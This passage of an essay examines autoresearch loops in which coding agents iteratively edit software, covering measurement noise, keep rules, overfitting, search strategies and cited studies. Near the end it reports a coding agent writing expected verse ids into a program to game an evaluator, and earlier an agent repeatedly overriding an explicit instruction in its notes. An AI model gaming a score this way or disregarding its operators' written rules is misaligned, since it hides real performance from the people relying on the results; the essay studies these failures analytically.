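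One metric with limits on the others is usually the best default, because most teams can say how much extra memory they would accept more easily than how many milliseconds a megabyte is worth. The drawback is that a loop gets stuck when every useful change crosses some limit. EnrichNode's loop combines a scoring formula with a limit by requiring a false-positive rate of zero, so every version it keeps gets the same 20 points for avoiding false positives.

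### How a naive rule manufactures progress

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing. The loop measures each one once and keeps it if it beats the best score so far. Counting the baseline, the loop takes 101 measurements of what is effectively the same software. The second measurement has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the expected number of changes kept is

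1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of 101 measurements will on average be about 2.5σ better than the true value. With σ at 100 ms, the log would contain four apparent improvements totaling 250 ms, even though the software's speed had not changed.

The lucky record can also make the loop reject real improvements. A later change that truly saves 100 ms has to beat a record that is 250 ms too low, and a single measurement will beat it only about 7% of the time.

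Karpathy's public loop uses this rule. Sharon, in *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, reports six "improvements" after 700 experiments and no confidence in any of them. Extending the same sum to 1/701 gives 6.1, so 700 changes with no effect would also have produced about six. Some of Sharon's six may still be real, because many changes to a training program make it clearly worse and so have little chance of setting a record by luck.

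Some tools report a confidence figure that does not solve the problem. pi-autoresearch divides the best improvement by the median absolute deviation of all the scores in the session, and labels a result of 2 or more "likely real". This formula does not adjust for the number of attempts. For normally distributed noise the median absolute deviation is about 0.67σ, so the best of the 100 worthless changes would get a confidence of about 3.7. Even the best of seven measurements of unchanged software would be expected to reach about 2.

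Measuring both the old and new versions again at every decision stops a lucky past score from becoming the record to beat. But if that is the only safeguard, the loop keeps more worthless changes, about 50 out of 100, because each has an even chance of beating the old version. The loop therefore also needs a margin, a minimum lead that the new version must have. The margin is naturally measured in standard errors, where the standard error is the typical error in the measured difference between the two versions.

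Hamm and Zhang tested this with a starting prompt that was already strong, so few real gains remained. They did ten runs per rule, and Qwen3-4B proposed 100 edits in each run. The table compares their results with the number of worthless changes expected to pass by chance.

| Margin | Worthless changes kept, out of 100 tried (calculated) | Kept edits that brought no gain (measured) | Average gain per run |
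|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 54 of 120 | 0.037 |
| One standard error | 16 | 9 of 39 | 0.034 |
| Two standard errors | 2 | 4 of 12 | 0.013 |

A margin of one standard error gave almost the same gain with a third as many edits. A margin of two standard errors lost most of the gain, at least within 100 proposals. A margin large enough to guarantee mathematically that the average never falls is impractical for most teams. In the simulations, with 100 test items per category, only one edit met that margin in 18,000 runs.

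### How many runs a decision needs

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect the team wants to detect. Suppose each version runs *n* times. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). At the conventional 5% level, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The team also wants good power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. For 80% power, the true effect δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the bar, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. So δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

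*n* = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16 σ²/δ² runs of each version

With noise (σ) of 100 ms and an effect (δ) of 50 ms, σ²/δ² is 4. Multiplying this by the unrounded factor of 15.7 gives about 63 runs per version. Detecting an effect of 25 ms would take about 250 runs per version, while detecting one of 200 ms would take about four. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for coding agents follow the same rule. They calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 full benchmark runs per agent and detecting a two-point improvement takes nine.

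This is expensive for a loop. Testing 100 changes with 63 runs of each version takes 12,600 runs, and two or three worthless changes would still pass, because a 5% test lets through 2.5% in the favorable direction. A cheap screen followed by a confirmation on new runs does better. uditgoenka, in *autoresearch v1.7.5*, recommends similar measures for noisy metrics, including repeated runs, a minimum improvement and confirmation runs. For the example above, the full procedure could look like this:

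```
measure the original version 20 times      # gives the noise and the guard levels
for each change:
    revert if any pass-or-fail guard fails
    run the current and new versions 16 times each, in random order
    revert if the new version is less than 35 ms faster on average
    run both again, 63 times each, in random order
    revert if these new runs show a gain of less than 35 ms
    revert if a limited metric is too far from the original version's level
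    keep the change
at the end:
    run the original and final versions 63 times each
    report this difference as the result
```

The bar of 35 ms is one standard error in the screen and almost two in the confirmation, so about 16 of 100 worthless changes pass the screen, and 0.4 on average pass both stages. The total falls to about 5,200 runs, but a change that truly saves 50 ms passes both stages only about half the time. Even if the goal is to find gains of at least 50 ms, raising the bar to 50 ms would make either stage alone reject half of the changes that save exactly that much.

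The 35 ms also works as a minimum effect size. With enough runs, even a 1 ms gain becomes statistically detectable, but it may not justify the code that produces it.

Stricter rules for keeping a change do not necessarily make the final software better. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving math problems. One rule chose the best rewrite on half of the test items and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, its final score was 1.6 points below that of the rule that kept any improvement, with a standard error of 1.2. A fixed significance test did worse, losing 7 and 12 points of gain on question classification. But a useless sentence in a prompt takes little effort to keep, while every change to a codebase has to be reviewed and maintained,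 so the case for a strict rule is stronger for code even if the final score is no higher.

The score used to choose changes should not also be used to estimate how much they helped. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) criticizes most automated research systems for using one score for both purposes. In Hu and Tang's main trial, the final score on the loop's own items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items when the loop used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. They also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from instructions that were already good. With 16 items, the average reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on new items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

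Scoring the first and last versions again on items the loop has never used corrects this. Hu and Tang did so with 64 items, using a tenth of the resources the loop had used. This removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

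Rerunning the same workload removes luck from the timings but not overfitting to the workload, which takes a held-out test to detect. Requiring gains to exceed a noise threshold does not prevent overfitting either. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran loops with such a threshold on four language-model tasks. By the 300th iteration, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times those on separate evaluations. Some of that gap arose because the separate evaluations used different tasks, such as science questions for a model that the loop had tuned on grade-school math.

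### The TDAD loop

Alonso and colleagues also ran an autoresearch loop on their own tool, TDAD, in March 2026. In each of 15 iterations, Claude Code made one change to TDAD's code or to the instructions the tool gives a coding agent. If the change passed the unit tests, a read-only evaluator, protected by a checksum, had a small model use the tool on 5 to 25 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The loop saved the version as the new best if the model resolved more issues than before, restored the best version if it resolved fewer, and left the change in place if the number was the same.

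Alonso and colleagues report that the loop accepted four changes and raised the resolution rate from 12% to 60%. The first change cut the instructions from 107 lines to 20 and raised the rate to 50%. The fifth iteration added a file listing the tests for each part of the code, which raised the rate to 60%. The other two accepted changes only matched that rate.

The standard error of such a score, for a true rate near 50%, is 22 percentage points on five issues, 16 on ten and 10 on 25. The accepted changes were scored on ten issues, so the rise from 50% to 60% came from one additional issue. The starting score of 12% is impossible on ten issues but matches three out of 25, which suggests that the loop's start and end were measured on different sets, one of which may have been easier.

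If the two figures are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval is about 4% to 30% for three out of 25 and about 31% to 83% for six out of ten, so chance in a single comparison is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But the 60% was also the best result of up to 15 attempts. With the finished tool, the model resolved eight of a separate set of 25 issues, or 32%. If every version in the loop had truly had that success rate, one measurement on ten issues would reach 60% about 6% of the time, and the best of 15 independent measurements would do so about 63% of the time. The 63% is only a rough guide because the real measurements reused the same issues and so were not independent.

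The separate set is the better evidence about the tool's benefit. Without TDAD, the model resolved six of those 25 issues. With it, the model resolved four more but failed two that it had solved before, for a net gain of 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 10. By the sample-size formula, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take 16 × 0.20 / 0.08² = 500 issues per version, where 0.20 is the average variance of a single pass-or-fail result. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues in total. Testing both versions on the same issues would cut the number needed to roughly 300 if their results differed as often as they did here.

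Shortening the instructions probably helped. The jump was large, and a small model has limited room for long instructions alongside the code it is working on. But the data are not enough to establish a gain of 48 points or to determine whether any of the other three changes helped.

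## Directing the search over many iterations

The keep rule applies only after an experiment has run, so it can't stop the loop from testing poor ideas all night. In Karpathy's loop, a poor idea wastes only five minutes, but when an experiment takes most of a day, the team has to think harder about which version the agent builds on, what it reads about earlier attempts, when it tries something different and how it uses the available computing time.

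### Twelve weeks of book recommendation at Amazon

Amazon faced these choices in a twelve-week trial on two parts of its book recommendation software. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 220 experiments revealed five ways long loops waste effort.

System A computes an embedding of 128 numbers for each of tens of millions of books, so that books the same customers buy end up close together. Its metric is recall at 6. For each book in a set of held-out purchases, the evaluator finds the six books with the closest embeddings and checks whether they include the customer's next purchase.

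System B gives each book a short sequence of codes. The first code places the book in a broad cluster, and each further code places it in a narrower one. The metric, weighted coherence, is the average similarity of books within a cluster, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first three levels.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could change | The whole training script | Settings and model architecture |
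| Time per iteration | 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs | 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU |
| Relative cost per iteration | About 760 | 1 |
| Iterations | More than 60, in 6 runs | More than 150, in 15 runs |
| Hand-tuned score | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best score from the loop | 6.90% | 0.735 |

Chandran and colleagues counted each of the five failure modes in the unit that suited it, so the table shows that all five occurred but not which was most common.

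| Failure mode | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failures, such as crashes and timeouts | 18% of iterations | 37% of iterations in the worst run |
| Retesting changes that had already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Continuing in an exhausted direction | 5 or more iterations | 5 or more iterations |
| Ignoring what an experiment costs | Compute lost with each crash | 10 iterations |
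| Pursuing the metric at the expense of its purpose | Not applicable, with one metric | None of 15 runs met all three usability criteria |

In System B's worst run, the evaluator couldn't process a batch ten times larger within its 600-second limit, and the loop lost 11 iterations in a row before a person stepped in. The agent also trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although program.md contained an instruction not to try this again because it caused overfitting. Each time, the agent argued that the circumstances had changed.

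The last failure mode came from the metric. The agent found it could raise coherence by allowing more codes, which split the books into smaller and smaller clusters until many of the deeper ones held a single book. The team limited this and added measures of genre purity and cluster size, but no run met all three targets. Engineers eventually dealt with the conflict in a separate step after the model.

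To reduce the waste on System A, the team divided the work among three agents. The Researcher, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a complete training script in each iteration. The Code Fixer, on Claude Opus 4.6, corrects the script before it runs. The Criticizer, also on Opus 4.6, suggests a new direction when progress stalls. The loop looks roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    script = Researcher(instructions, recent results, best script, advice)
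    script = CodeFixer(script)
    train the model and compute recall at 6
    if the score beats the best by the required margin:
        keep the script and delete the advice
    if the best score rose by less than 8% over the last 5 iterations:
        advice = Criticizer(history)
    add the result to the instructions
```

The 8% is relative to the best score, so a best score of 5% would have to rise by 0.4 percentage points in five iterations to avoid triggering the Criticizer. Chandran and colleagues found that a three-iteration window reacted to noise and an eight-iteration window wasted too much compute.

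The Code Fixer replaced a reviewing agent that described problems and left the Researcher to correct them. The reviewer had returned malformed output 14 times in a row, and the Researcher had put the same forbidden file operation back into its script six times. In its first deployment the Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU for more than ten hours.

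System B had no such check. Its loop reverted changes that failed, and a person revised the instructions between runs. Chandran and colleagues recommend this approach when experiments are cheap, and a check beforehand when they are expensive. If 18% of iterations fail, a check that prevents every failure is worth up to 18% of an iteration's cost. That is tens of dollars on System A, where an iteration costs hundreds, but well under a dollar where an iteration costs a dollar or two.

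### Whether the added agents caused the gain

Amazon introduced the agents one after another, and the best score rose at almost every stage.

| Setup, in order of introduction | Best recall at 6 |
|---|---|
| Tuning by hand (four engineer-weeks) | 3.79% |
| Researcher, changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Researcher, changing any code | 4.17% |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% |
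| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% |

The final figure is a peak. When the team tested the winning model on purchases from 11 dates, recall averaged 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so the gain over the hand-tuned version is 1.63-fold on average and 1.82-fold at the peak. The loop's own record also lists 6.90% for this model, which suggests that the loop happened to score it on the most favorable date. These results are all offline, and Amazon had not yet reported a live test.

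Chandran and colleagues conclude from the sequence that the added agents produced the gain, and that more iterations alone would not have. However, each stage started with the best script and accumulated findings from earlier stages, so the score could have kept rising even if the new agent had contributed nothing. They reply that the Researcher alone had stalled at 4.17% regardless of how many iterations it ran, but they don't say how many it ran. They also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the effect of accumulated iterations.

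The evidence for the Criticizer is stronger than the table alone shows. With recall at 5.48%, it wrote that the problem lay in the input data and told the Researcher to represent explicitly which books customers buy together. The Researcher did so, and recall reached 5.98% within three iterations. That is 0.50 of the 1.42 points gained after the Criticizer was added, and later iterations that built on this change added the rest. But the Criticizer acts only after a poor stretch, when results often improve anyway.

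The 14 bugs show that the Code Fixer saved computing time, but not which changes to the model raised recall from 4.17% to 5.48%, or whether the Researcher would have found those changes without help.

A fair test would start several loops from the same saved script, half of them with the Criticizer and half without. With three loops of five iterations in each half, this would take 30 iterations, about half as many as System A's whole campaign. On System B, 30 iterations would cost about 4% as much as a single System A iteration. Amazon did not try an automated Criticizer on System B. The agent raised coherence from 0.348 to 0.691 in the first phase, and reached the best score of 0.735 after a person told it to combine purchase data with the text of the books.

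One of System A's most useful changes came from the Researcher rather than the Criticizer. During an unrelated experiment, the Researcher noticed that about 83% of books had no embedding because no purchases in the data linked them to other books. It wrote a fallback that computed their embeddings from text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Chandran and colleagues point out that the agent could notice the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

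### What the agent reads about past experiments

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a loop needs a record of its earlier experiments. In May 2026, the team ran Claude Opus 4.7 on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, with ten minutes of training on eight H100 GPUs. Ten agents each worked on one aspect, such as architecture, optimizer or vocabulary. Before each session, an agent received the best results so far, a summary of earlier ideas and the ten most recent trials, including the reasons for any crashes.

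Ning and colleagues compared this setup with three others and gave each one 200 trials. All started from a published program that scored 1.0810 bits per byte.

| Setup | Best score (lower is better) | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared record | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One general agent | 1.0754 | 14 |
| Ten specialists without the record | 1.0774 | 3 |

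Without the record, the agents found nothing new in their last 125 trials, partly for a reason specific to this contest. The best program was already close to the ten-minute limit on evaluation, and the agents could learn this only from the record. Without it they exceeded the limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for the specialists who had it. A single sentence in the instructions could have given them the same information, so a record may help less in a loop with no such limit. The ten identical agents also had the record but still exceeded the limit in 59.0% of trials, so the record alone was not enough to prevent this.

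Each setup ran only once, so another run could easily reverse the 0.0023 difference between specialists and one general agent. Removing the record had a larger effect, which fits the pattern of the trials.

Records are most useful when they show exactly how an attempt failed. In a longer run of 900 trials, one promising idea produced a program 2,056 bytes over the size limit. The loop recorded the excess, and nine trials later an agent freed enough space for the idea to fit. The result became part of the final program. If the log had recorded only that the trial failed, the idea would probably have been lost.

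But a long record can also be hard to use. In *Rehearse* (2026), Ji and Ding tested whether language models can predict which of two proposed changes will help more. They took 366 pairs of changes from the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code of published machine-learning papers. In 296 pairs, only one change had helped. In the other 70, both had helped, and the models had to pick the one with the larger gain. Three models from mid-2026 (hy3-preview, glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4) judged the pairs, and the results are averages over the three. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if it chose the same change both times.

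Judges with no record of earlier attempts were right in 82.8% of their verdicts at the start of a run, but in only 56.9% once the loop had accepted three or more changes. They also became more willing to decide, giving a consistent answer on 85% of late pairs and 76% of early ones. Ji and Ding then gave them different kinds of history for the late pairs:

| History shown to the judge | Correct verdicts on late pairs |
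|---|---|
| None | 56.9% |
| The full log | 70.8% |
| The model's reflections on earlier attempts | 74.1% |
| A summary of the log | 80.9% |
| Only attempts similar to the proposed change | 83.5% |

The last method compares the text of the proposed change with the text of past attempts and shows the judge only the close matches, using one line for each to give the change and whether it worked. Overall accuracy without history was 77.6%, which implies that only about a fifth of the verdicts, or some 60 pairs, came from late in a run. With so few pairs, the 2.6-point lead over a summary is too small to mean much, but the gap between either method and no history is large enough to matter.

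The reason accuracy fell is less clear. The late pairs may simply have been harder to judge. In the same logs, the share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onward, and the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A difference in difficulty wouldn't affect the comparison between kinds of history, because the judges saw the same pairs each time.

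A simpler rule, choosing whichever change was less similar to past failures, was right only 52.4% of the time. A failure often indicates that the opposite change would work. In one run, lowering the weight decay setting from 0.2 to 0.15 made the model worse, while raising it in three steps to 0.35 improved the model each time. A loop that stops changing a setting after one failure will miss such gains.

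Ji and Ding also tested the method in working loops, with 4,000 training runs in total. On Karpathy's task, they ran five loops of 100 experiments for each setup, using hy3-preview. The ordinary loop improved the score by 7.1% on average. Proposing five ideas and running the first gave 6.9%, so having more ideas did not help by itself. Letting the judge choose among the five gave 8.4%, and adding the similar past attempts gave 10.7%. In tests with other models on image classification and forecasting, the full method beat the ordinary loop in nine of ten paired runs.

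The comparison counts only training runs. It leaves out the 20 extra model calls the method makes per experiment to judge ten pairs of ideas in both orders. That overhead is small when an experiment takes half an hour, as it did here. If a benchmark takes two seconds, running all five ideas is faster and directly measures which is best.

### Different edits with the same idea behind them

A loop can also stop trying new kinds of ideas while still logging many experiments. He and colleagues found that their loops' gains were overstated at least twofold by the 300th iteration, and they traced part of the problem to the agent's choice of ideas. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 on four language-model tasks, three to five times each, and sorted each accepted change into one of nine categories, such as optimizer, architecture or data.

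The text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but the ideas behind them became less varied. On one task, training a model to follow instructions, the ideas went from the equivalent of about six equally common categories at iteration 30 to about three at iteration 300. On another, training a small model from scratch, 74% of the changes accepted by iteration 200 adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. One late series of changes moved the warm-up from 200 steps to 240 and then down to 220.

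He and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about tuning optimizers, so they suggest it often. Small adjustments produce small but steady gains that pass the keep rule. These successes are then added to the agent's history, which leads it to suggest more of the same.

One of their comparison methods shows how little the loop gained from adapting. It collected 200 edits from the model at the start and then tried them in random order, without the agent learning anything from the results. Multiplying each method's gain in the loop by the share that carried over to separate tests gives the real improvement after 300 iterations:

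| Task | Ordinary loop | Random edits from the initial list | Loop with added variety and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model (reduction in loss) | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Math problems (points) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Rewriting prompts (points) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Inside the loop, the ordinary agent's gains looked about twice as large as those from random edits, but most of that advantage disappeared on the separate tests.

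The method in the last column makes three changes. It draws several proposals and favors categories the loop has rarely tried recently. It rejects proposals whose descriptions closely resemble any of the last 200 accepted ones. Every ten iterations, it compares the gain measured in the loop with the gain on a separate test and returns to an earlier version if the two differ too much.

Because this method uses the separate test, He and colleagues also scored the loops on a hidden test that no part of any loop could access. The method kept 74% of its gain on the hidden test, down from 79% on the separate test, while the ordinary loop kept 41%, down from 44%. The drops were similar, so the method's use of the separate test does not explain its advantage.

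The two ways of increasing variety raised the share that carried over to the separate test from 44% to 71%, even though neither used that test. The periodic check alone raised it to 67%, although the ideas remained nearly as narrow as before. Lack of variety is probably one cause of overfitting, but a loop can also reduce overfitting without making its ideas much more varied. Raising the model's temperature had almost no effect on variety or overfitting.

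Most of this evidence concerns machine learning, but He and colleagues also ran a small trial on ordinary software. In two runs, an agent spent 150 iterations speeding up a Python program that analyzes logs. The number of distinct kinds of idea fell from 11 to 5, and 66% of the late changes involved caching or very small optimizations. Only 58% of the speed gain carried over to new inputs. A team can detect this narrowing of ideas with little effort by labeling each accepted change with a category and counting the labels every 20 changes or so.

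### Building on one version or several

Karpathy's loop builds only on the current best version, so it can miss changes that help only in combination. Tree search can go back to any earlier version and try different changes, and evolutionary methods keep a population of versions and sometimes combine two. Both can preserve changes that help only in combination, but they also run some experiments on versions that are not the best.

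Karpathy's simple loop nearly matched the best of the six search strategies compared in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, May 2026). Each strategy had three runs of 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, and all used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. Scores are improvements on a held-out test as a fraction of the metric's full range. The tree search from AI Scientist-v2 averaged 0.193, Karpathy's loop averaged 0.192, and the other four strategies scored between 0.132 and 0.178. The number of tokens a run used was unrelated to its result.

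The two leaders did well on different tasks. On a task about measuring privacy, Karpathy's loop scored 0.575 and the tree search 0.482. On a task about learning from unlabeled images, the loop scored 0.003 and the tree search 0.113. Zou and colleagues suggest that building on one version works when many small changes help, and that branching works when few of them do.

They then designed a strategy that starts like Karpathy's loop and, when progress stops, branches out from the best few versions found so far. It averaged 0.208. The strategy is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because they designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks. Results also varied a great deal between runs. On one task, the tree search's three scores had a standard deviation of 0.34, which alone gives its 18-task average a standard error of about 0.011, not much smaller than the new strategy's lead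 of 0.015.

In *GEAR*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for keeping several versions. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 on Karpathy's task for 100 experiments per method. The ordinary loop found nothing new after experiment 50 and finished at 0.9823 bits per byte. Three methods that kept several versions reached 0.9800, 0.9791 and 0.9766. But they ran each method only once. When Ferreira and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same program, its results had a standard deviation of 0.0027 between runs, so only the 0.9766 result beats the ordinary loop by clearly more than luck would often produce.

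In the best run, the agent's second experiment added a layer to the model, which worsened the score, but the method kept this version. Much later, after the agent had halved the batch size, nine layers worked better than eight, and ten soon worked too. The ordinary loop also succeeded when it retried nine layers, but it failed twice with ten. A single line of versions can therefore recover some rejected ideas if the agent tests them again.

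Jeddi and colleagues also found that putting the rules for choosing versions in the prompt or in code affects which versions get combined. When the prompt asked the agent to combine varied versions, it used the same pair in 28 of 29 combinations. A program that made the choice used 35 different pairs. Amazon's agent similarly ignored its note about 100 epochs. If a rule has to hold throughout a long run, a program should enforce it.

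### When to change direction

*Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (2026) gives an explicit rule under which the loop drops an approach when results stop improving, when an experiment refutes the assumption behind it, or when no reasonable refinements remain. The loop then takes an unused idea from a list and looks for an earlier saved version that already has what the idea requires. New ideas can come from a person, a second agent such as Amazon's Criticizer, or published research, which some agents read before they start.

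How long to wait for an improvement depends on how often changes succeed. If each change has probability *p* of improving the score, the chance of *w* failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*w*

In the AutoSOTA logs, 43% of later changes helped. At that rate, five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 6% of the time, so they are a reasonable sign that something is wrong. In Ning and colleagues' run of 900 trials, only 36 (4%) set a new best score. At that rate, the chance of five trials in a row without a new best is 82%, and it takes 73 in a row to bring the chance down to about 5%. Amazon's window of five iterations would have interrupted that run repeatedly.

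The success rate usually falls as a run goes on, so a window that suits the first day may be too short for the third. A team can estimate the rate from the last few dozen experiments and adjust the window.

### Loops that rewrite their own search

Some researchers let an agent improve the search procedure as well as the software. Qu and Lu did this in *Bilevel Autoresearch* (March 2026), using DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model on Karpathy's task. An inner loop tried 30 changes per run. An outer loop could adjust the search by freezing unproductive settings, or write new Python code that changed how the inner loop chose its experiments. They ran each of four combinations of these methods three times.

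| Setup | Change in bits per byte in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | −0.009, −0.008, −0.011 | −0.009 |
| With freezing of settings | 0.000, −0.010, −0.009 | −0.006 |
| With freezing and new search code | −0.065, −0.011, −0.058 | −0.045 |
| With new search code only | −0.001, −0.063, −0.039 | −0.034 |

Qu and Lu report a fivefold improvement from letting the loop rewrite how it searches. But all four large gains depended on discovering that a smaller batch size works much better on their GPU. The ordinary loop first tried a larger batch, which failed, and then kept repeating two other changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. The outer loop made things worse in one respect when it reacted to the failed increase by freezing the batch size, which ruled out a decrease.

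The new code may well have helped to break this habit. In one successful run, it kept a list of recently tried settings and blocked the agent from returning to them. But the last row of the table weakens this explanation, because two of those three runs found the smaller batch even though the generated code was never successfully used. The numbers are also very small. Of the six runs of the ordinary loop and the full system, two found the smaller batch. Both used the full system, which would happen one time in five by chance alone.

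The best method in Jeddi and colleagues' trial could also edit its own search procedure. It made six edits, each correcting a fault in how it paired versions, such as combining a version with its direct ancestor. This run also benefited from halving the batch size early. Both trials show that an agent can find and fix obvious faults in an existing way of searching, but neither shows that it can invent a generally better one.

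Changing the search code during a run adds risks. Qu and Lu had to discard a preliminary run because a loading error had silently kept the old code in place. A loop that replaces its own search code should record which version chose each experiment.

### How to spend the computing time

Running experiments in parallel saves time but not computing power. Ning and colleagues' ten specialist agents completed about 18 trials an hour, compared with 2.3 for a single agent, so 200 trials took about 11 hours instead of 88. The speedup was eightfold rather than tenfold because the agents shared GPUs and waited in a queue.

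*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a loop that runs one experiment at a time, so that the agent can attribute each result to one change and use it to choose the next. Running experiments one at a time matters most when they depend on one another. Parallel runs are better suited to separate ideas, such as a new data format and a different cache. If the metric is running time, parallel experiments need separate machines, because sharing one would slow them down and distort the measurements.

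Another way to save compute is to reject ideas before testing them. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a search that began with 152 proposed directions for making coding agents more efficient. The search first examined records of earlier runs to find work the agents could have avoided. Each selected direction had to include a specific source of waste and a change that would remove it. Separate loops then developed the selected directions in depth. For ordinary software, a profiler can help find avoidable work.

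How much to spend on one task is harder to decide in advance, but returns often fall quickly. In Ning and colleagues' 900-trial run, the first 200 trials produced 89% of the total gain. The other 700 used more than three times as much compute and lowered the score only from 1.0731 to 1.0722. That improvement may be worthwhile in a contest that ranks entries by the fourth decimal place, but most software teams would gain more by starting the loop on another task.

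## Preventing the agent from gaming the score

As real improvements run out, shortcuts make up a growing share of the changes that can still raise the score. Suppose each proposed change has a 1 in 200 chance of gaming the score. Over 300 experiments, the chance that the agent proposes at least one such change is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The keep rule will then retain the change, because it depends only on the score, and every later version will build on it. Such specification gaming doesn't require intent to deceive.

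An agent can game the score by writing the expected outputs of particular test cases into the code, by making the program skip part of its job, or by using leaked information, such as an old results file or another run's solution. It can also pursue a goal that nobody assigned, which wastes the run even if it doesn't game the score. Rerunning the same benchmark exposes changes that were kept only because noise made them look better, but a gamed program usually gets the same inflated score again.

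### Two agents and a Quran recitation checker

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that accidentally gave the agent an opportunity to cheat. The team's software helps people memorize the Quran. Users recite to a Telegram bot, a speech-recognition system produces an imperfect transcript, and the software identifies the verses. It must also divide the transcript's words among those verses and reject recordings that are not recitation. The team had 258 recordings with reviewed answers, including four recordings that were not recitation.

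The score adds three errors, so lower is better:

score = detection error + split error + rejection error

Detection error measures wrong or missing verses. Split error is the share of words assigned to the wrong verse, and rejection error is the share of non-recitation recordings that the program accepts. A program that rejects everything scores 2.

Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's coding agent Codex (running GPT-5.5) had three runs each. Every run started from the program that rejects everything and could last for 30 experiments or one hour. The evaluator was read-only.

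| First study, runs 1 to 3 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.0875, 0.0852, 0.0621 | 0.0061, 0.0101, 0.0050 |
| Experiments | 13, 12, 13 | 30, 16, 22 |
| Lines of code | 202, 292, 341 | 456, 387, 486 |
| Verse ids written into the code | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |

Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude Code's, but all six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. It standardizes the spelling, finds the right chapter from short sequences of words, and aligns the transcript with the verses. By the point where Claude Code stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Codex then wrote special cases for the recordings it still got wrong. One of its programs recognizes a single garbled transcript and returns the matching verse. Claude Code refused to write such cases and described its remaining errors as unwinnable.

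The evaluator made memorizing easy because it scored the agents on the same recordings they were working on and printed the expected verse ids after each failure. The labels for two recordings were inconsistent, so even the official answers would have scored about 0.008. Two Codex runs did better than that, scoring 0.0061 and 0.0050. The count of 19 to 41 ids includes some legitimate constants, such as those marking chapter boundaries, so the number of memorized answers may be lower.

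For a second study, the team set aside 107 recordings as a held-out test and left 151 for the loop. They also removed the expected ids from the failure report, told both agents about the held-out test, and gave each run a fresh copy of the repository without any history. This time Codex's programs contained no verse ids.

| Second study, runs 1 to 3 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the loop's recordings | 0.0441, 0.0982, 0.0661 | 0.0075, 0.0451, 0.0082 |
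| Held-out detection and split error | 0.0796, 0.1534, 0.1306 | 0.0869, 0.0882, 0.0793 |
| Held-out rejection error | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |

Codex's detection and split errors averaged 0.085 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, although Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's programs to transfer badly. Codex's extra effort on the loop's recordings apparently didn't make its programs worse on other recordings. This doesn't show that memorized answers transfer, because the new programs contained none and the team had no unseen recordings on which to test the old programs.

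Codex did worse than Claude Code on the full score, at 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its runs accepted a recording that it should have rejected. The held-out test has only two such recordings, so one mistake adds 0.5 to a run's score. The team had predicted that Codex's scores would worsen far more than Claude Code's between the loop's recordings and the held-out ones, and it counts this prediction as confirmed. Codex's scores worsened by 0.231 on average and Claude Code's by 0.052, but most of that difference comes from the same recording. Without the rejection error, the figures are 0.065 and 0.052.

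### What the study can and cannot establish

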